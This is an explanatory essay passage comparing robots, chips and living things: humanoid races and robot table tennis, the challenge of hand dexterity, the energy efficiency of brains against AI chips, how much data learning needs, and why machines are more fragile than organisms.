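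These are company results, but external umpires attended four of the nine sessions. In those sessions Ace won every match against two women, Miyuu Kihara and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, half of its matches against one man and a third of those against another. Several games ended 11–10, so the matches seem to have used a local variant of the international rules, which require a two-point lead. All eight players were new to Ace and might do better once they had learned how it plays. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

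Ace is strong evidence that machines can match people at a fast physical skill, including judging spin and bounce. But its body would be useless for almost anything else. Humanoids are further behind. The robot in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls thrown by researchers and once sustained a 106-shot rally with a person. That is impressive for a machine that also has to keep its balance, but a thrown ball is much easier to return than a professional's serve.

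### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Legged robots have also improved quickly at running on roads. Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025 and another in April 2026, each alongside a race for people.

| | 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra | 2026 winner, Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 21.1 km | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Known falls | 1 | 1 |
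| Battery changes | 3 | not in the official result |
| Fastest man in the human race | 1 h 2 min | 1 h 7 min 47 s |

Only four of the 21 robots in the first race finished within the four-hour limit, according to Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), and one robot's head fell off. The winning team's chief technology officer told Asia Times that his robot fell because its battery failed, and that other teams replaced their whole robot several times during the race.

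In 2026 Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor, beat the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds by almost seven minutes. It navigated by itself, as did about 40 percent of the robots. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the end, and that people helped it up. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it. According to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so its adjusted time was 57 minutes and 59 seconds.

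A local development agency with an interest in promoting robots organised the race, but electronic chips and pressure mats recorded the times, and a judge in a golf cart followed each robot. That makes the race better evidence than a company's video, which shows only the attempts the company chose to publish.

In 2024 Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots of every size. People are no longer faster over 21 kilometres of road, but horses may still be. They have averaged about Lightning's speed in 160-kilometre endurance races while carrying a rider, although their compulsory rest stops don't count towards the time. The Beijing course had slopes and narrow sections but no rubble, mud or deep snow, where Burden and colleagues found that animals had the greatest lead.

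Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. PBS (2026) reports that Honor gave Lightning legs 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Overheating is one limit on how long a motor can work hard, so better cooling was a sensible way to seek more speed. If Fern is right, the race somewhat weakens the claim that the best way to improve running robots is to make better use of existing parts, because better parts can still make a large difference, at least on a road.

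### The energy cost of a step

The robots' energy use was not measured in either race. Few developers publish such figures, and *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* found no data on running endurance or power consumption for most robots.

The figures that do exist vary widely. In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues estimated that ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid, had a cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance) of 3.2, compared with about 0.2 for a person. At that rate, a 50-kilogram robot uses about 1.6 megajoules to walk one kilometre (3.2 × 50 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1,000 m), which is all the energy in a kilogram of the Zephyr's batteries. A person of the same weight would burn about three grams of fat to walk that far.

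ASIMO is an old design, and robots can walk much more efficiently. Ranger, which was designed to do so, covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single charge. Burden and colleagues put its cost of transport at half that of a person. But it averaged only 2.1 kilometres an hour, on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. ASIMO used energy to control its balance. Ranger saved energy by giving up nearly every ability except walking on flat ground, whereas a person can walk efficiently and also step over a rock.

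### Why hands are harder than legs

A running foot touches one surface at a time, and only briefly, but a hand has to keep hold of objects that slip, bend or break, often while moving them against something else. During this contact, errors in movement that would hardly matter in empty air can produce large forces.

Suppose a robot is pushing a plug into a socket and its hand is one millimetre too far forward. If it takes 100 newtons to push the arm back a millimetre, the arm presses on the socket with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. A soft fingertip that yields a millimetre for every newton presses with only one newton. This softness, which engineers call compliance, makes contact much safer. But a soft finger also bends under load, so the robot cannot reliably locate its fingertip without touch sensing or vision.

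Grip has a similar problem. Two fingertips holding a glass must each press with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the weight of the glass and μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and glass. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, so with a coefficient of 0.5, each fingertip has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.1, the minimum rises to 15 newtons. A camera can't measure friction directly, but people feel the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip and tighten their grip before they drop it.

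Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers of humanoids have badly underestimated the importance of touch. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

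Most industrial robots don't have fingers. They use suction cups or a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* explores the idea that living hands are versatile because of complications in their anatomy and nerves that engineers usually try to avoid. This could explain why hands are so difficult to copy, since a simpler mechanism is easier to model and control but may lack what makes a hand useful.

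### Moravec's paradox and the missing data

Skills people take for granted can be the hardest to automate. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it.

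The age of a skill can't be the whole explanation, though. Seeing is ancient too, yet computers became good at recognising objects in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train them on. Language models later learned to write from the enormous amount of text people had already produced. The skills machines have learned well are often ones that people had plenty of recordings of, or that a computer could practise in simulation. Running fits this pattern, because a simulator can give a robot millions of practice steps. Hands are harder to simulate, because the program has to get friction, soft skin and crumpled cloth right. Even for Ace, which handles one ball with one racket, Sony used data from real matches to correct its simulation of how the ball flies and bounces.

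Brooks's argument is mainly about data. He points out that engineers spent a century learning to record and transmit sound and pictures while keeping what listeners and viewers need. Speech recognition and image labelling relied on that work, and language models relied similarly on writing. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. Figure and Tesla nevertheless planned to train their humanoids on videos of people using their hands, and Brooks thinks such videos leave out too much.

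Other developers have a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says this leaves out force at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, and touch. He estimates from published videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but not for putting a key in a lock.

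One of Brooks's readers objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that a person without touch couldn't reach into a bag and find the right object without looking. Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once said no machine could master language from text alone, without experiencing the things that words refer to. Language models proved them wrong, so perhaps robots could learn dexterity from enough video. But the reader added that the internet had supplied the text for free, and that nothing comparable exists for dexterity.

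### Can one model learn every task?

Several companies are trying to overcome the shortage of data with robot foundation models. These are neural networks trained on recordings from many robots and tasks, often after training on pictures and text. The companies hope that what a model learns from folding shirts will help it pack boxes, so each new task needs fewer examples.

Holson proposed fifteen challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, reported that its robots had done several of them, including washing a greasy pan and making a peanut-butter sandwich. By the company's own count, about half of the attempts succeeded after extra training on each task, which is too unreliable to be much help. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and relied mainly on cameras,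 which suggests that a machine doesn't need anything like a human hand to do such tasks.

Independent results have been less impressive. In 2025, University of Pennsylvania researchers tested one of the company's earlier models in about 300 trials, and on average it got less than halfway through a task. The laboratory, objects and camera positions were new to the model, as a customer's home would be.

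The success rate is much higher when the task never changes. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. Its target was to place over 99 percent of them correctly. The figures come from the company itself, and ordinary factory robots have done this job for decades. The results show that a humanoid can keep working for months, but not that it can cope with variety.

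Long tasks also require far greater reliability at each step than short ones. If clearing up a kitchen takes 20 steps and a robot has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole job only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). This rises to 82 percent if the robot's chance of success at each step is 99 percent, and to 98 percent if it is 99.9 percent. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better, unless a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a plate.

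### A limit or a young technology?

Burden and colleagues believe that legged robots will one day outrun animals. They know of no fundamental barrier to building a power supply that stores more energy than an animal's and delivers it faster. Animals have had a long head start, with a thousand to ten million times as many generations as robots, but engineers, unlike evolution, can copy a good design from one robot to another. The winning time in Beijing fell by more than two thirds in a single year, which suggests that the technology is young and not yet close to its limit.

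Rapid progress at running doesn't guarantee rapid progress with hands, however. Organisers can time a race to the second, and engineers can build a robot specifically to win it, but nobody has a comparable measure of usefulness around the house. Human hands prove that dexterity is physically possible. Brooks doubts that cameras and today's training methods will give it to robots, but he agrees that machines with a proper sense of touch might achieve it.

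One of Brooks's worries does come from physics. A humanoid twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, so he expects it to need at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it falls, it releases sixteen times as much energy, because the weight also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay three metres away from any full-sized walking robot. Wheels or a lighter body would reduce the danger but sacrifice some of the advantages of a human shape.

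The forecasts differ much more than the evidence does. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for robots, called the remaining work "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot expected useful household humanoids to take five more years, according to Caixin's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025). Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. All three have a commercial interest in the question, including Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

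Brooks also predicts that in fifteen years many machines will be called humanoids but will have wheels, grippers or suction cups, and one to three arms. If he is right, robots could take over much physical work without any of them matching a human body. Each would be suited to certain jobs, as Ace is to table tennis, and customers would rearrange their kitchens and factories to make those jobs easier.

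## Are brains and cells more efficient than computers?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind that runs the largest AI models draws well over a thousand. This doesn't prove that the brain is the better computer, as people often assume, because watts measure only how much power a machine uses. Efficiency also depends on how much computing the machine does, and plausible estimates of that for the brain differ by a factor of ten thousand.

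### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two (0 or 1) to one (0). Under the second law, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain some by absorbing heat.

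A computer that never discarded information could avoid using this energy. Ordinary chips discard information constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. Engineers have proposed reversible computers, which keep enough information to run backwards. According to *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing* (2023), the Landauer limit for these computers may fall to zero, leaving only the energy needed to compute at a finite speed. That energy rises with speed, so many slow parts working together can come much closer to the minimum than one fast part can. Brains also use many slow parts working together, though they are not reversible.

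### How close cells come

Cells process information whenever they make a protein. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids in the order specified by a genetic message. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy this takes with the minimum any physical process would need. Picking one amino acid out of 20 requires at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each amino acid, which is about 26 times that minimum.

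*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy chips use. The table compares these with the figures for cells. The minimum for a chip is the energy needed to erase one bit at 27 °C.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 26 |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 165 |
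| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Fetching one bit from memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Even the most efficient gate is more than a thousand times further from its minimum energy use than the ribosome is. Moving data takes far more energy than switching gates, because the chip has to charge and discharge its wires. Kempes and colleagues put the best supercomputers of their day at 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation. That is about 180 million times the limit, or eight orders of magnitude, although they write seven.

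Part of the ribosome's advantage comes from being slow. It adds at most a few dozen amino acids a second, while a gate can switch billions of times a second. *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel* (Çetiner, Raz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a pressure valve from the bacterium *E. coli*, used as a one-bit memory, came close to the Landauer limit when switched slowly. Carefully built artificial devices have reached the limit too, so this efficiency is not unique to living things.

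Kempes and colleagues also leave out the energy needed to pull amino acids from the surrounding fluid. Including it would raise the minimum and make the ribosome look more efficient. But the smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because most of their new protein only replaces damaged protein. Natural selection may also explain little of the ribosome's efficiency, since perhaps most chemical processes that could do its job would be about as efficient. *Life's Energy and Information* (2020) adds that all such estimates depend on what counts as processing a bit.

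Cells clearly use less energy per simple step than computers do, but this doesn't settle the question for brains, because thinking relies on signals between neurons, not on ribosomes. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit, which overlaps with the range for logic gates. *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates* estimates that one nerve impulse takes about a billion ATP molecules, or tens of billions of times the Landauer limit for one bit. However, an impulse may reach thousands of synapses, so it does more than a single switching operation.

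### What a brain gets for 20 watts

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating it.

The method he trusts most adds up what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

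Another method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computing those machines need to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does. He also used the Landauer limit to set a ceiling, since a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, however it works. He discussed the fourth method, based on how much information the brain moves around, only briefly.

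Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. His range is much narrower than the one Sotala collected, but he cautions readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. When two researchers tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, a device whose workings people understand completely, the methods failed to explain how it processed information.

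NVIDIA rates Rubin, an AI chip that went on sale in 2026, at up to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, and assumes 1,800 watts per chip in one of its systems. That works out to up to 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which we can compare with the brain's efficiency.

| Computing that matches a brain (FLOP per second) | Power that Rubin chips would need | Which is more efficient |
|---|---|---|
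| 10¹³ | 1 W | Chip, about 19 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 103 W | Brain, about 5 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10.3 kW | Brain, about 500 times |
| 10²¹ | 103 MW | Brain, about 5 million times |

Brains and chips are equally efficient if the brain's computation is equivalent to about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is well inside Carlsmith's plausible range. Either could therefore be more efficient, and neuroscientists don't know enough about neurons to say which.

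These figures overstate the chip's efficiency. They are a manufacturer's preliminary peak figures, and real programs rarely reach the peak. The chip also needs cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which use more power. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip. At that power, if programs reach 40 percent of the peak, the brain's lead in the second row grows from 5 times to about 18 times.

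Memory is a more serious problem, which Carlsmith deliberately set aside. If each synapse stores about five bits, a brain's synapses hold 60 to 600 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, so it would take roughly 200 to 2,000 chips to hold a network the size of a brain, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. Those chips could run many copies of the network at once, but someone who wanted only one copy would still need all of them. The brain avoids this problem by storing information and computing with it in the same place, which also saves the energy needed to fetch it.

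### Has evolution already reached the limit?

If the brain wastes most of its energy, engineers who match its efficiency will still have room for large improvements. Yudkowsky thinks it does, and has put its energy use at about a million times the thermodynamic minimum. By contrast, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency*, published on the online forum LessWrong, that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for its size, so the first machines to match it will already have made most of the possible gains.

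Cannell bases his case on energy needs beyond Landauer's minimum. A bit that uses only kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts, is wrong about half the time, and he calculates that a reliable one needs as much as 1 electronvolt. He treats each tiny segment of a wire as copying the bit from its neighbour, so a signal needs a similar amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. Synapses use continuously varying signals instead of 0s and 1s, and he estimates that a multiplication accurate to 8 bits takes about 100,000 charged particles. On these assumptions, the brain's wiring and its synapses each need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, half the usual figure.

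He also attributes the slowness of neurons to heat. Running the same parts a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster about 10 megawatts. At 10 megawatts, something the size of a head would get hotter than the surface of the sun. This is a good reason for an animal to think slowly, but it matters less to a company that can spread the same computation over a cooled building.

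*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes all of the added energy requirements. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but physics allows the computer to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication can be digital instead of using continuous signals, and digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a minimum of about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's method. The energy used in wires is not a physical minimum either, because moving a bit does not require erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

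Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which throw this energy away, and that reversible ones may never be practical. He agreed that he should say so more carefully. This concession makes his claim a forecast about engineering rather than a statement of a physical limit, and long-range forecasts of that kind have a poor record.

Even the narrower claim met strong objections. Cannell and two others funded a contest to check his analysis, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning arguments. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, objected to treating a wire as a row of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the whole wire rises with it almost at once, so bits aren't copied from one segment to the next. Another contributor calculated the energy loss in an ordinary 100-metre cable. With one watt going in, the cable loses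 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second, which works out to 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit for each millimetre. Cannell's claimed minimum was about 10. The cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, but its loss is less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum, so that minimum isn't a law of physics. The contest's organiser, who had previously given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

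*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) estimates an even higher efficiency for the brain, 79 percent, based on a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts and about 3 watts used for computing and communication. The paper calls its limit a rough reference, and the figure is hard to believe. To need at least 2.37 watts for erasure, the brain would have to erase 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or 8,000 bits for each FLOP at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. The paper gets such a high number by treating each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as erasing the previous one, but most of the detail in those signals may not affect what the person thinks or does.

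The efficiency limit for chips themselves is probably more useful for forecasting. Ho and colleagues (including Ege Erdil, another of the contest's winners) estimated it for conventional, irreversible chips. They put the minimum energy for switching a transistor at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules and assumed that a 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors. After adding the energy used by wires and leaking current, they estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, aiming for accuracy within a factor of ten. A Rubin chip achieves about 1/240 of that with 4-bit numbers.

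A chip at the efficiency ceiling would perform 9.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 20 watts, which is almost the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. If he is right, conventional chips could improve enough to match the brain, and they could easily pass it if his middle figure is correct. But nobody knows whether manufacturers can get near the ceiling, and Ho and colleagues point out that chips become more efficient partly by becoming more specialised.

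### Learning from less

Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning, because they need far less data. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. His total may be somewhat high, because developers count tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. But even half that total would far exceed the roughly 16 million words that a child who hears 15,000 a day has heard by the age of three.

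The gap has grown since then. The Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. At Pinker's rate, that is over half a million years of speech. The leading American laboratories don't publish such figures for their current models, but NVIDIA's advertising uses the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

One reply is that a fair comparison would include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain. This reply has some merit, but the genome can't store what the child later learns. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. It also doesn't encode English or any other language. Children must inherit mostly a layout for the brain and a good way of learning, and a developer would have to discover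 these to match children's efficiency.

Children also learn from more than words, because they see and touch the things people talk about and adults respond to them. Pinker noted that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. GPT-3, by contrast, learned from text without anyone responding to it. Language models also learn things that young children don't. A three-year-old can't explain a tax return or write in 119 languages, as Alibaba says Qwen3 can. Comparing word counts makes the model look less efficient partly because its training text covers far more subjects.

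Researchers have tried training models on amounts of data closer to what a child receives. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the early teens. Its organisers reported that the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. However, the tests covered grammar and fairly simple comprehension, and the winning models couldn't hold a conversation. In 2024 a team at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that one small child wore on his head. Given a word and four pictures, the model picked the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So some of what children learn can be learned from the little they see and hear, though a two-year-old learns far more from it than the model did.

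A trained model can also learn quickly from material placed in its input. Google tested Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, by giving it a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. The company reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This is closer to how an adult learns than to how a child does. It suggests that the first training may partly substitute for evolution, requiring enormous resources only once and allowing the model to learn new skills with fewer resources afterward. That would help little in fields where no book exists, such as dexterity.

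### Eighteen years of brain power

Training also uses energy, and here it is possible to put a brain and a machine on the same scale. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 18 years:

20 W × 8,766 hours × 18 = 3,156 kWh

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to 21.6 million kWh, excluding cooling, which is the energy 6,700 human brains use while growing up. Current training runs are probably larger. A run that used the full 100 megawatts of NVIDIA's site for 30 days would use 72 million kWh, enough for 22,500 brains.

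But developers can copy a trained model, while each person has to be educated separately. If the energy used in training is divided among 22,500 copies, each copy's share equals the energy a brain uses during childhood. With a million copies, the share falls to 72 kWh, which a brain uses in five months.

The comparison also depends on how long people and models work after training. People work for perhaps 40 years after growing up, so their 3,200 kWh comes to 80 kWh per year of work. Companies often replace a model within a year, so its training energy divided among a million copies would also be about 80 kWh per year of work. Divided among a hundred million copies, it would be about 0.8 kWh. These figures exclude failed experiments and earlier models, which can use more energy in total than the final training run.

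The human estimate is also incomplete because it counts only the energy used by the brain. An average American uses about 80,000 kWh of energy a year, counting heating, transport, industry and everything else. On that basis, the 72 million kWh would raise only 50 Americans to adulthood, not 22,500. This comparison is fair if the question is how much energy it takes to produce one more worker, but not if the children would exist anyway.

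In August 2025, Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If the answer saves somebody a few minutes of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain alone would have needed, and the rest of the person's body draws another 80 watts meanwhile. But the figure is Google's own, and someone may have to check the answer or ask three more times before the task is finished. AI agents that work through long jobs by themselves also use much more energy. NVIDIA says they use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications, which would raise the figure to 3.6 watt-hours, or what a brain uses in 11 minutes.

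### When electricity is cheap

Electricity costs an employer very little compared with labour. Suppose it costs 10 cents per kWh and each Rubin chip accounts for 2,500 watts. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second matches a brain, the electricity costs 1.4 cents an hour. If it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is hundreds of times as efficient, but the electricity still costs only $1.43 an hour, far below the American minimum wage of $7.25. Efficiency alone would keep machines out of ordinary work only if matching a brain took close to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at which point the electricity would cost about $14,000 an hour.

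Chips cost more than the power they use. A chip that sold for $50,000 and lasted five years would cost $1.14 an hour, over four times as much as its electricity. Neither expense is a reason to doubt that machines can outthink people, provided somebody can write or train the software.

Efficiency matters more for how many such machines there can be. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. A billion machines that each matched a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 4 percent of it. At 10¹⁷ they would need four times as much as the world produces, and the price of electricity would soon rise. People would then keep much of their work simply because power stations take years to build.

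Efficiency also matters for any machine that has to carry its own power supply. One kilogram of the Zephyr's batteries would run a 20-watt brain for almost 22 hours and a Rubin chip for less than 15 minutes. Robot makers therefore use smaller chips that run less capable software, or connect the robot to a data centre by radio, which works for planning a route but is too slow and unreliable for catching a falling glass.

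## Are machines more fragile than living things?

A machine that works faster and more cheaply than a person may still be a poor replacement if it keeps breaking down. Living things seem to have an advantage here. Someone with a cut finger usually recovers without help and keeps working in the meantime, while a car with one broken belt may not move at all.

### Hiding errors and exposing them

John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, observed in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (a 1948 lecture published in 1951) that when part of an organism malfunctions, the organism keeps the effects small, carries on, and makes repairs at leisure. Computer engineers instead made every error as conspicuous as possible, so that somebody could stop the machine and replace the faulty part before it did more damage.

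One reason is that a single wrong step can ruin a long calculation. Von Neumann illustrated this by comparing how nerves and computers send numbers. A nerve reports pressure by how often it fires, which amounts to counting. Sending the number one million this way takes a million pulses, but losing one hardly matters. A computer needs only 20 binary digits for the same number, but a mistake in the first digit changes it by 524,288.

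Von Neumann didn't think machines had to be like this. He said engineers were "scared" of isolated errors because they understood their machines so poorly. Their methods for finding faults worked only when a machine had a single fault, and a machine that had begun to malfunction would probably get worse. He also blamed the materials. Metal parts inside a vacuum tube could touch and weld themselves together, whereas the membrane of a nerve cell usually closes up again after an injury.

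Transistors have replaced vacuum tubes. Von Neumann estimated that a long calculation might take 10¹² operations, at a time when an excellent telephone relay failed about once in 10⁹ operations. A component running at 2 gigahertz completes 10¹² steps in about eight minutes, and ordinary computers run for weeks without a noticeable hardware fault.

### What spares and repairs can do

A machine with enough parts can be unreliable even if each part is very reliable. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, needs all of them, and each has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving an hour. The machine then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving an hour (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and only about a 9 percent chance of surviving a day.

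One remedy is redundancy, which means having more parts than the job requires. If every part has a spare that takes over instantly, the machine stops only when a part and its spare both fail. But the spares gradually run out unless somebody replaces the failed parts.

| Design | Chance of surviving 1 hour | Chance of surviving 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 90% | practically none |
| One spare for each part, no repairs | 99.999% | about 0.01% |
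| One spare for each part, repairs every hour | 99.999% | 99% |

Organisms combine redundancy with self-repair. People have two kidneys and can live with one, and their skin and bones heal. Organisms also show graceful degradation, meaning damage reduces what they can do without stopping them altogether. *Design for Robustness*, a review of what structural engineers can learn from nature, describes how a threatened spider can shed a leg, sometimes before the leg is damaged.

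Machines can use the same methods. Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, describe one: have several components do the same calculation and take a majority vote. If three components each make an error 1 percent of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. The component that counts the votes can fail too, so it also needs duplicates.

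Modern data centres rely heavily on backups. Meta reported that training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Most interruptions came from faulty hardware, and one bad chip could stop the whole job. But the system regularly saved its progress and restarted from the last copy, so the chips still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

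Von Neumann's contrast therefore fits the computers of 1948 better than a modern data centre, although people still have to replace failed chips. Wrong answers can also be harder to notice than crashes. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a LessWrong post, points out that engineers now design systems to recover from crashes, but that recovering from wrong answers is harder.

### Prepared for the expected

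In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that evolution and design both produce systems that cope very well with the disturbances they were shaped for and very badly with others. In their model, a forester wants to grow as many trees as possible and knows that lightning usually strikes the north side of the forest. She cuts many firebreaks there and few in the south, where they would only take up space. Ordinary fires then burn small patches, but a spark in the south can destroy most of the forest.

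The account applies to living things as well as machines. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that an organism can withstand large changes in its environment but still die easily if a germ or poison damages the mechanism that keeps it stable. HIV, for example, has only nine genes, but untreated, it usually kills people by destroying immune cells.

Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for this pattern in three computer models of how cells grow and divide. They varied the models' settings to find which steps were sensitive to small changes. The fragile steps included targets of cancer drugs then in clinical trials. Doctors can thus use fragility, since a drug has to disrupt a cell that resists most other disturbances.

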